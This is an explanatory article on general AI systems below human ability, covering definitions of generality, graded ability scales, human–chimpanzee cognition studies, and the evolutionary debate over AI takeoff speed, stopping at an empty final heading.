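# General AI systems below human ability: how long they last and what large numbers of them could change

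## What it means to be general but below human level

A general AI system can attempt most kinds of cognitive task, such as summarising a letter, planning a journey, finding the fault in a computer program or guessing why a customer is angry. A sub-human general system can attempt the same range of tasks but does most of them worse than a competent adult. Nothing alive fits that description, because human performance defines "human level" and other animals cannot attempt most of these tasks.

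Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI with roughly human breadth, have several names for general systems that are below human level. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "below-human AGI" for the first of its four stages, which is followed by human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, prefers "infrahuman".

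### Breadth and level

The phrase "human-level AI" covers both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them, though these can vary separately. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Below human level | At or above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Few kinds of task** | a chimpanzee | a chess program |
| **Most kinds of task** | a general but weak machine | a person |

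The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else. Yudkowsky's *General intelligence* illustrates this narrowness with AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo could not have telephoned Lee in the middle of the night to tire him before the next game, although this would also have improved its chances, because it planned only over legal Go moves and could not learn about telephones or sleep. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky illustrates human generality by contrasting bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, with a human who sees both and imagines a dam with a honeycomb structure.

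The chimpanzee in the table is narrow compared with people when both are judged on a list of tasks that people drew up. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people, dolphins, elephants and mice are all general, over partly overlapping sets of tasks. Its examples are that no animal learns chess and no human learns to speak an animal's "language".

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that grades systems on the way to AGI, rates generality and performance separately. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold, and performance is how well it does a given task compared with people. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" requires at least the median of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system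 outperforms everyone. A general system earns a grade only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results are not enough. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did most other things at about the unskilled level. The rating is now dated, but it shows that real systems have fit the fourth combination in the table.

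Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also require both breadth and level: an AGI must match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score ten abilities, from mathematics to hearing, out of ten points each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, though newer models have since overtaken both. Because the total combines breadth and level, very different systems can get the same score. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with 5.7 points in every ability would also score 57.

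### Measuring breadth without level

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a way to measure generality by itself in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They begin with the kind of system discussed here, a generic assistant that can do a wide range of tasks, but only simple ones. On their account, an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is.

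One measure of generality starts with a plot of an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. The area under this curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. The spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M is the integral of h·ψ(h), measures how far the agent's successes stray from the easy end of the difficulty range. Generality is 1/S.

An agent can be more capable than another but less general. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none harder has a capability of 2. Its M is also 2, so its spread is √(4 − 4) = 0 and its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 8 has twice the capability, 4. Its M is 16, so its spread is √(32 − 16) = 4 and its generality is one quarter.

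Real test results show the same separation between capability and generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series that followed those progressions and missed easy ones that didn't. Among 496 people who attempted maze puzzles, capability and generality had almost no correlation (0.03). The correlation was 0.92 on an object-recognition test, but that test covered a small range of difficulty, and its design may have produced the figure. Most of the tests vary the difficulty of one sort of puzzle, which is much narrower than the range of things a person can do, such as cooking, arguing and keeping accounts. The results also depend on how the researchers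 rank tasks by difficulty. They do establish that a weak agent can be general in a precise sense. The same paper, from 2021, describes large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

### Grades of relative ability

Yudkowsky's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* sets out a scale of AI ability. Each grade compares an AI, within one domain, with the people who build or operate it. The entry appears in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The chess dates are Yudkowsky's own examples.

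| Grade | What it means | Example from computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | 1966, against a human master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is definitely weaker but finds some surprising moves | 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | The AI wins some contests and loses others | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | The AI does as well as exceptionally competent people | Just before 1996 |
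| Superhuman | The AI always wins | 2006 |

Higher on the scale, an AI is "efficient" when human advice can no longer improve it, which Yudkowsky thinks happened with chess programs around 2016. A "strongly superhuman" AI outdoes people by orders of magnitude or wins in ways that shock them, and an "optimal" one plays perfectly, as checkers programs have done since 2007. The order is not strict. Optimal play in tic-tac-toe is not superhuman, because people can learn it too, and an AI that astonishes masters may still make occasional mistakes that they can see.

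Operators expect to outperform an AI at either of the two lowest grades, strictly infrahuman and infrahuman. They expect a strictly infrahuman system to use only tactics they already know, while an infrahuman system may use one they had not thought of. Because an AI can be worse than its overseers overall and still find something they missed, being below human level does not guarantee that it is harmless.

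In the par-human row, Yudkowsky changes the opponent from a master to a strong amateur. The home computer of 1991 would have been graded one level lower against a master. Anyone who claims that an AI is at, above or below human level therefore needs to say which humans they mean. Yudkowsky also rejects the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, with conversation and arithmetic at about the same standard, which he thinks is unlikely in machines.

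### Whether a weaker general mind is possible

Arbital suggests treating general intelligence as a kind of superdomain, to which the same grades apply as to a single domain such as chess. An infrahuman level of general intelligence is then conceivable, although no animal displays one because the jump from chimpanzees to humans was apparently so large.

*General intelligence* gives a reason to take seriously the idea of a general AI below human level. Evolution built people on top of earlier primates, so humans have inherited abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting other people, as well as whatever lets them learn calculus. A designer might leave out the inherited extras. The resulting mind could be weaker than a human brain and still learn an enormous variety of subjects. Yudkowsky expects it to be a form of mind that nobody has seen before, rather than something resembling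 a disabled person. The argument reasonably relies on ignorance, since nobody knew when Yudkowsky wrote whether a mind could be broad without being as strong as a human's. It doesn't estimate how weak a mind could be and remain general. The chatbots of 2023 are better evidence, since they were both broad and mostly unskilled.

One could object that "general" is not a real category. *Human ≠ AGI* observes that people are quite good at finding short routes between many points, but so bad at finding the longest route that one of the simplest rules of thumb beats them. It concludes that general intelligence is not something a system either has or lacks. Yudkowsky accepts that no mind is perfectly general, since it is easy to build a code-breaking puzzle that no general mind small enough to fit inside the universe could solve, even though the puzzle's maker knows the answer. But he denies that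 such limits make the difference between humans and chimpanzees unremarkable. These views are compatible. If generality comes in degrees, calling a machine general means only that it can attempt most of the kinds of task that people do.

### The 2008 picture of the scale

Much of the later argument about these machines goes back to two drawings in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. One is a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. (The phrase has also been used to insult mentally disabled people, and it appears here only because the debate uses it as a label.) People use this left-to-right scale in everyday life, where they deal only with other people.

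On the longer line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues right towards minds far beyond any human. Yudkowsky puts the two people at almost the same point because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He calls whatever separates them "engine tweaks" and argues that the difference in brain design between either of them and a chimpanzee is much larger.

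The essay criticises a third version, which Yudkowsky says the researcher Carl Shulman spotted in the work of some academics. This version evenly spaces a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein along the line. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took a similar view when he saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006, and told him that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

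That disagreement is hard to settle because none of the lines has units. The blogger Scott Alexander, restating the picture in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), lists several yardsticks: the evolutionary work needed to produce a difference, the number of neurons, differences in brain structure, and performance on tasks. As Alexander sets it out, Yudkowsky argues that on any of them the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, is more careful. It separates performance from the effort of building a machine that performs that well, and finds no good measure of performance that works across different organisms. Hofstadter and Yudkowsky may have had different quantities in mind, since Einstein can be far from the average in achievement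 and close to it in anatomy. Some writers infer from the short distance between an average person and Einstein that AI will cover it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* casts doubt on whether intelligence has a linear order at all.

The range of human ability is easier to measure on a single task, such as chess. Chess players have Elo ratings based on their results against one another, and AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. This range leaves out people who cannot play at all, and AI Impacts notes that on most tasks some people score at the very bottom. A sub-human general system belongs on Yudkowsky's longer line in the empty stretch between the chimpanzee and the least able person, or slightly above it, among people less able than a competent adult.

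### Agents and copies

Two machines at the same point on the line can have very different effects, depending on whether they act by themselves and how many of them are running. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, to reach a goal. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Being an agent is also different from being general. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to a system that works alone, and note that the owners of a capable general system may choose to give it little freedom.

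Training a chimpanzee to do a job produces only one worker, whereas anyone with a trained model's file and enough computers can run many instances of it, or copies, at once. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues noted a related problem in testing, where adding the same odd AI agent to a group several times, which is very easy to do, can change the group so much that the ordinary members start to look like the exceptions. Outside the laboratory, an employer or an attacker could use thousands of copies, each less capable than a competent adult. How much that would change depends partly on what the copies can do together and partly on how long AI stays at this level.

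## What separates human from chimpanzee cognition

Extinct relatives of modern people, such as *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, probably had minds between those of chimpanzees and the least able people, a range that is now empty. Psychologists cannot test these extinct species, so they can only compare living apes with living people, while anatomists compare brains and fossil skulls.

### Brains and neurons

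*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Genetic dates depend on assumptions about how fast mutations build up. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the oldest species that anyone has placed on the human side of the split is *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, which lived in what is now Chad about 7 million years ago. If it belongs there, the split happened earlier than the genomes suggest.

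The same paper gives an average chimpanzee brain volume of 405 ml. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers of southern African hominin diversity* reports a range of 307 to 461 ml across individuals. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* gives about 1,350 ml for modern humans, a little over three times the chimpanzee average. Most of the growth came in the second half of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early member of the human lineage from about 4.4 million years ago, had a brain of only 300 to 350 ml. *Australopithecus africanus* had about 450 ml, and over the next three million years brain volume rose to about 1,500 ml in Neanderthals, more than people have today.

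Neuron counts are less certain than brain volumes. The usual figure for a human brain, 86 billion, comes from breaking brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting the neuronal nuclei in samples. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, puts 69 billion of those neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that language and planning depend on.

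The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is based on the brains of four men. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five women and gave an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers whether sex, age, brain weight or laboratory error could explain the difference and finds none of them convincing. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure, although Lent's own group had produced the lower one.

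Data on chimpanzees are even scarcer. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates 28 billion neurons for the whole brain. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places in half of one animal's cortex and estimated that it had 3.7 billion neurons, which would mean about 7.4 billion for both halves. For the human cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. People have between 1.4 and 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as that chimpanzee, depending on which study is right.

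### Apes and young children on the same tests

The most thorough behavioural comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007), which tested two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from other people, young children should outperform apes on social tasks but match them on physical ones.

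The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children could walk and talk but were years away from reading, arithmetic and school. Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. In a typical task, an experimenter sat behind a window and hid a reward in one of two or three places, and the participant chose a place by putting a finger through a hole.

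| Scale | What the tasks required | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Keeping track of a hidden reward as it moves | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger amount, sometimes after an addition | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | Finding a reward from its noise or shape; using and choosing tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
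| Social learning | Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | Following and producing gestures | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | Following a gaze; seeing what someone tried and failed to do | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |

The overall scores closely match the second hypothesis. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the results contained no general factor, meaning no single underlying ability accounted for who did well across the tasks. They conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply "more cerebral horsepower".

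The contrast between the social and physical results is less stark in the individual tasks than in the averages. Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks partly because of a single trial, in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. Without that trial, the children would lead on physical tasks by about 73% to 67%. About two-thirds of the children's lead on social tasks comes from three social-learning trials. If those trials are left out as well, the social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still much larger than the physical lead.

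Herrmann and colleagues offer another reading of their results. Children also did better than chimpanzees at working out where food was from the noise it made, from the shape of what covered it and from the properties of a tool. The human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's goals. The comparison is also unbalanced because humans designed and ran the tests. The researchers reply that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that a human partner put apes at a disadvantage, and that the children were shyer than the apes around new objects and people.

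### Memory and reasoning in chimpanzees

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, primatologists at Kyoto University, reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu did a memory task much more accurately than any of the adult humans who tried it. Five numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touch screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. The player then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Matsuzawa speculated in Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* that human ancestors had lost this kind of memory in exchange for abilities such as language.

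However, Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the people had not practised. Other researchers later trained two people on the task, who then matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students, who did substantially better than the chimpanzee. Collins reviews the dispute in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and rejects the claim that chimpanzees have superior memory, citing a 2022 estimate that they can hold only about two items in working memory, fewer than human adults. Samples of one ape and two students are too small to establish what either species is capable of, but the results remove the main evidence for a trade-off between memory and language and show how much of a gap between species can come from training.

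Even so, Ayumu's performance was impressive for an animal with a third of a human's brain volume. The young chimpanzees in Matsuzawa's research were much weaker at other tasks. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that they did worse than people at imitation and at matching things across different senses.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested whether chimpanzees can weigh evidence by giving them conflicting clues about where food was. The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker than the old one and changed it when the new clue was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. They could also discount a clue that turned out to be misleading. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a test in which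 a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and took it for food. When the experimenter pulled out a stone, the chimpanzee switched to the other box, although it had no new clue about that box.

Apes have done less well on other reasoning tests. In one, an experimenter hides a reward in each of two pairs of cups and then reveals the contents of one cup. If it is empty, its partner must hold food, and the ape should choose from the same pair. If it holds food, its partner must be empty, and the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random would switch 66% of the time. In an earlier study, chimpanzees switched in 52% of trials when the cup was empty and in 85% when it held food, so they used the information, but far from perfectly. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task in great apes* (2025) found a much smaller effect in a mixed group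 of apes, which switched in 60% of trials when the cup was empty and 69% when it held food, and did not find the pattern in its chimpanzees.

Apes also struggled in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026), where only one of 12 animals passed the first experiment. A few more passed the follow-ups, possibly because they had learned a rule of thumb. Together, these studies suggest that chimpanzees reason rather than merely react, but they leave open how far that reasoning extends beyond simple choices about food.

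### A larger brain of the same kind

One explanation of the human advantage is that people have more of what other primates have. Herculano-Houzel argues for this from anatomy. In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size, so a primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times as heavy. From measurements of other primates, Herculano-Houzel calculated that a primate brain weighing 1.5 kg, the weight of a human one, should have 93 billion neurons, which is close to the 86 billion measured in humans. The prediction is less accurate for the human cortex, which has 16 billion neurons instead of the predicted 25 billion. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, with similar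 proportions of cell types.

The total number of neurons cannot explain the difference, because an elephant has 257 billion, more than a human has. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports that only 5.6 billion of these are in the cortex, fewer than a chimpanzee has there, so supporters of this explanation emphasise the number of neurons in the cortex.

If the human brain is a larger version of other primates' brains, we also need to explain why human cognition looks so different. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a person has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon, yet the difference in ability between gorillas and humans seems much larger than that between baboons and gorillas. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability could grow much faster than their number, and might jump when the number passes some threshold.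 The idea is difficult to test because the paper doesn't estimate where a threshold would lie.

If brain size were the whole explanation, the children in the 2007 study should have led on physical tasks by about as much as on social ones. However, the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the benefit of a larger brain might not have shown yet. Testing older children would not settle the question, because by the time children are clearly better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, they have also had years of conversation and teaching, which could explain their lead instead.

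### Changed learning machinery

Evolution may also have changed how the human brain is organised or what it is disposed to learn. If so, young children should show particular strengths before they have had much teaching, and human brains should differ from ape brains in more than size.

Anatomical studies disagree, especially about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* repeats an old estimate that this region makes up nearly 30% of the human cortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* counted neurons instead, drew the region's boundary further forward, and found only 7.6% of the human cortex's neurons there, about the same share as in comparable areas of a mouse's cortex.

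On the other side, *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* compared scans and found that, after adjusting for total brain size, parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes were larger in humans than in chimpanzees. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* reports that human frontal lobes are no larger than expected for an ape with a brain that size, but argues that changes in connections and chemical signalling matter more. Counting neurons would not detect such changes, so the findings about overall numbers do not rule them out.

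The behavioural evidence is stronger. Children scored 86% on social learning and chimpanzees scored 10%, which is the kind of specific early difference that this explanation predicts. Tomasello proposes that the underlying change is "shared intentionality", the ability and motivation to form joint goals with other people and to attend to the same things together. For example, a person might point something out to a friend just so that both can look at it.

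### Cultural learning

Cultural learning means acquiring skills and knowledge from others, so that each generation starts from what the last one knew. Some apes also pass on habits, such as ways of using tools. In humans, improvements accumulate. Someone modifies a tool or method, others learn the modified version, and a later generation improves it again. After enough rounds, the group has techniques that no member could have invented alone.

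This process depends on accurate copying, and people copy more than they appear to need, including steps in a demonstration that have no visible purpose. Psychologists call this over-imitation. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless step along with the useful ones. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking achieved nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children still copied it.

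Although the chimpanzees look more sensible in that test, copying helps when a step matters for reasons the learner cannot see, as is the case in many human techniques. In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon process it over several days by scraping, grating, washing and leaving it to stand. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who tested each step might reasonably drop the rest. The household could then be slowly poisoned over years without knowing why. A child who copies every step avoids this without needing to understand the chemistry.

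Henrich's examples also suggest how little a human brain can do without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a fern, without preparing it as the local people did, and both men died. They had normal adult brains and a European education but lacked the local knowledge they needed to survive.

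A person raised without any culture would have no language, number words, writing or inherited tools, and would have to work out everything else within a single lifetime. Herrmann and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a child who grew up outside human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. They did not test this, and nobody could do so ethically. Children rescued from extreme isolation are poor evidence because they have usually suffered neglect and malnutrition too.

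Some indirect evidence supports this. The toddlers in the 2007 study handled quantities no better than chimpanzees, although people later learn algebra. Herrmann and colleagues also cite a study in which young children and great apes had similar preferences when keeping track of locations, while older children followed the conventions of their own culture. Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone could write or do written arithmetic, so neither a larger brain nor new wiring can explain why people acquired those skills when they did.

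### What the evidence favours

The evidence best supports the view that accumulated culture supplies most of what an educated adult can do and a chimpanzee cannot, and that an evolved talent for learning from others makes this accumulation possible. Culture cannot be the whole explanation. The sanctuary chimpanzees had grown up in close contact with human carers and still learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. Living in a sanctuary is very different from being raised as a human child, but the gap in social learning is large enough that the learners probably differ as well as their surroundings.

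It is much harder to say where that talent came from. Brain size, brain organisation and culture all changed in the human lineage, and they probably drove one another: large brains were more useful to better social learners, and richer cultures rewarded better learning. No living species has a human-sized primate brain without human social learning, or the reverse, so no natural comparison can isolate one cause. Even the children's early lead is ambiguous, because at two and a half they had already been talking for about a year and may have learned some of their social skill from other people. The biology therefore does not show how large a change in the brain was needed before culture could build on it, and arguments from human evolution to AI depend on the size of that change.

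## The argument from evolution that the gap is short

Several writers on AI infer from human evolution that machines will move quickly from about a chimpanzee's level of general ability to a person's. If they are right, sub-human general systems will exist only briefly. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals with brains to apes, but only a few million more to get from apes to people.
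2. The brain changed little during those last few million years.
3. The gain in power was vast. People have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable.
4. Machine intelligence works in the same way, so a small change in an AI's design can also produce a vast gain in what it can do.

Conclusion: a machine near the chimpanzee's level may need only a small further step to reach the human level.

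Writers who use the argument often leave premise 4 unstated. The other premises are about animals, though, so without it nothing follows about machines.

### Support for the premises

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) likens the differences between people to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants", the same point he makes with his two drawings of the scale. In support of premise 3, he points out that early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and that nobody judging them by the standards of other animals would have guessed that their descendants would build tanks.

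The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on the book, he attributes human dominance to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. Bostrom is mainly interested in what machines could do once they surpass people, but the same reasoning applies to machines approaching human ability.

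In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander uses premise 1 to make a rough estimate of the gap in years. He counts evolution from the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago. The human lineage covers the last 7 million years, or 1.4% of that time. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so 1.4% of its history is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and the estimate depends on the starting date. Counting from the first mammals, roughly 200 million years ago, would give more than two years.

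Premise 2 is harder to pin down, because the human brain has over three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. That can sound like a large change or a small one. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and did so again between chimpanzees and people, but only the later increase led to mathematics and spaceships. (The counts given earlier put the later increase closer to a tripling.)

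Brain size may not be the right measure of the gap between chimpanzees and people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that most of the difference lies in how their brains process information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He reasons that if an early hominid's brain had only needed to grow fourfold to become a human one, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

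This makes it less obvious that the brain changed "little", because a new way of processing information could be a large change. In 2021 Yudkowsky defended the premise by arguing that natural selection can add only a limited number of useful genes in a few million years, so whatever turned an ape's brain into a human one cannot have required very many. His argument limits how much could have changed but doesn't identify what did. The biological evidence also leaves the size of the change open, so premise 2 is plausible but unproven.

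In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also considers whether intelligence became harder to improve as it approached the human level. He sees no sign of this in the fossil record, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He finds further evidence in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking brought little further benefit, selection would have favoured a smaller brain that saved the energy. Instead brains grew, which suggests that better processing made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps may lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

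Yudkowsky concludes that gains in intelligence did not require exponentially larger brains. If the same is true of machines, developers would not need enormously more computing power to get from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence. But he concedes that the evidence provides very little quantitative information, and that the most impressive gains all come from one species.

### Christiano's reply about usefulness

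The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people overtook apes quickly but denies that we can infer much about AI from this. His essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) challenges premise 4, the assumption that machines will improve the way brains did.

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave more offspring in its present surroundings. A chimpanzee's success at this depends little on inventing tools, doing science or building on others' knowledge. Christiano would therefore not be surprised if some simple change could make chimpanzees much better at all three. Selection might never have produced that change, because it cannot favour a trait for benefits that only distant descendants will receive. It also acts mostly on individuals, while much of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group. A person who teaches the next generation, for example, gains little from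 it.

Christiano argues that selection gradually changes the quality it selects for, but other qualities can change abruptly. In his view, human technological ability rose abruptly because evolution had not previously selected for it. AI developers want useful systems from the start and will keep whichever changes make their systems more useful, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily than human technological ability did.

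Alexander illustrates the reply with a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices and hires salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would never have had such an easy improvement left to make.

If Christiano is right, a chimpanzee is a poor guide to what a general machine slightly weaker than people could do. A chimpanzee cannot do office work, but evolution never selected it for that. A machine with similar general ability could be much more useful if its developers had selected for usefulness throughout. Developers might also accept a slower or more expensive system to get one that handles many kinds of task. In that case, general systems would arrive while they were still weaker than people, and people would start using them before anyone built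 stronger ones. Christiano also forecasts how this would affect economic growth.

There is another reason to expect weak machines to be useful when weak animals are not. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that people can make up for the abilities a machine lacks. An employee can check a program's figures or handle the customers it cannot understand. A wild animal, without such help, has to be reasonably good at everything it needs to do to survive.

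Christiano also argues that the evidence from apes can only be as strong as his alternative explanation is implausible. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly under steady selection, and let *s* be the chance, judged before looking at apes and humans, that selection would change direction in the way he describes. A sudden jump in human ability would then have a probability of at least *s*, so observing one can multiply the odds that intelligence is inherently prone to jumps by at most 1/*s*. The odds can at most double if *s* is one half, but could rise tenfold if it is one tenth. The strength of the evolutionary argument therefore depends on *s*, which nobody has a good way of measuring.

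Later events support part of his reply. People found many uses for the chatbots of 2023, so useful general systems did arrive before human-level ones. But the evolutionary argument is about how long such systems will last, and their arrival does not settle that question.

### Whether apes were one simple change away

Ngo tests Christiano's reply with two questions. He gives a 50% probability that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems. He says both numbers are very hard to make meaningful.

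To answer the question about chimpanzees, Ngo divides the abilities behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at general and social skills but very weak at cultural ones. Ngo considers three explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

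| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Such skills are not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise sharply once the other skills are good enough |
| Selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Progress could be smoother when developers select for usefulness |
| They are too complex to evolve without the other skills | 15% | Developers could add them quickly once the other skills are in place |

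The first explanation draws on experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately skills pass from one learner to the next. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable, whatever selection favoured beforehand. But this calculation covers only one skill. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so different skills would become reliable at different stages, and a species' whole stock of knowledge might grow more gradually than these averages do.

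The explanation that best fits Christiano's reply is that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. Language is no use to a speaker without a listener. The listener needs a reason to trust the speaker, and the speaker needs a reason to share information. These obstacles could have kept useful skills from spreading. Ngo doubts that this is the full explanation, because animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, often first among relatives. He still considers it the most likely of the three, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

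As for complexity, Ngo points to human infants' remarkable ability to learn language. If that ability depended on general skills that apes never had, no simple change could have given it to a chimpanzee.

He splits his estimates almost evenly, giving a combined 55% to the two explanations that would make rapid progress in AI more likely and 45% to the one that supports Christiano.

### Whether developers could miss a similar change

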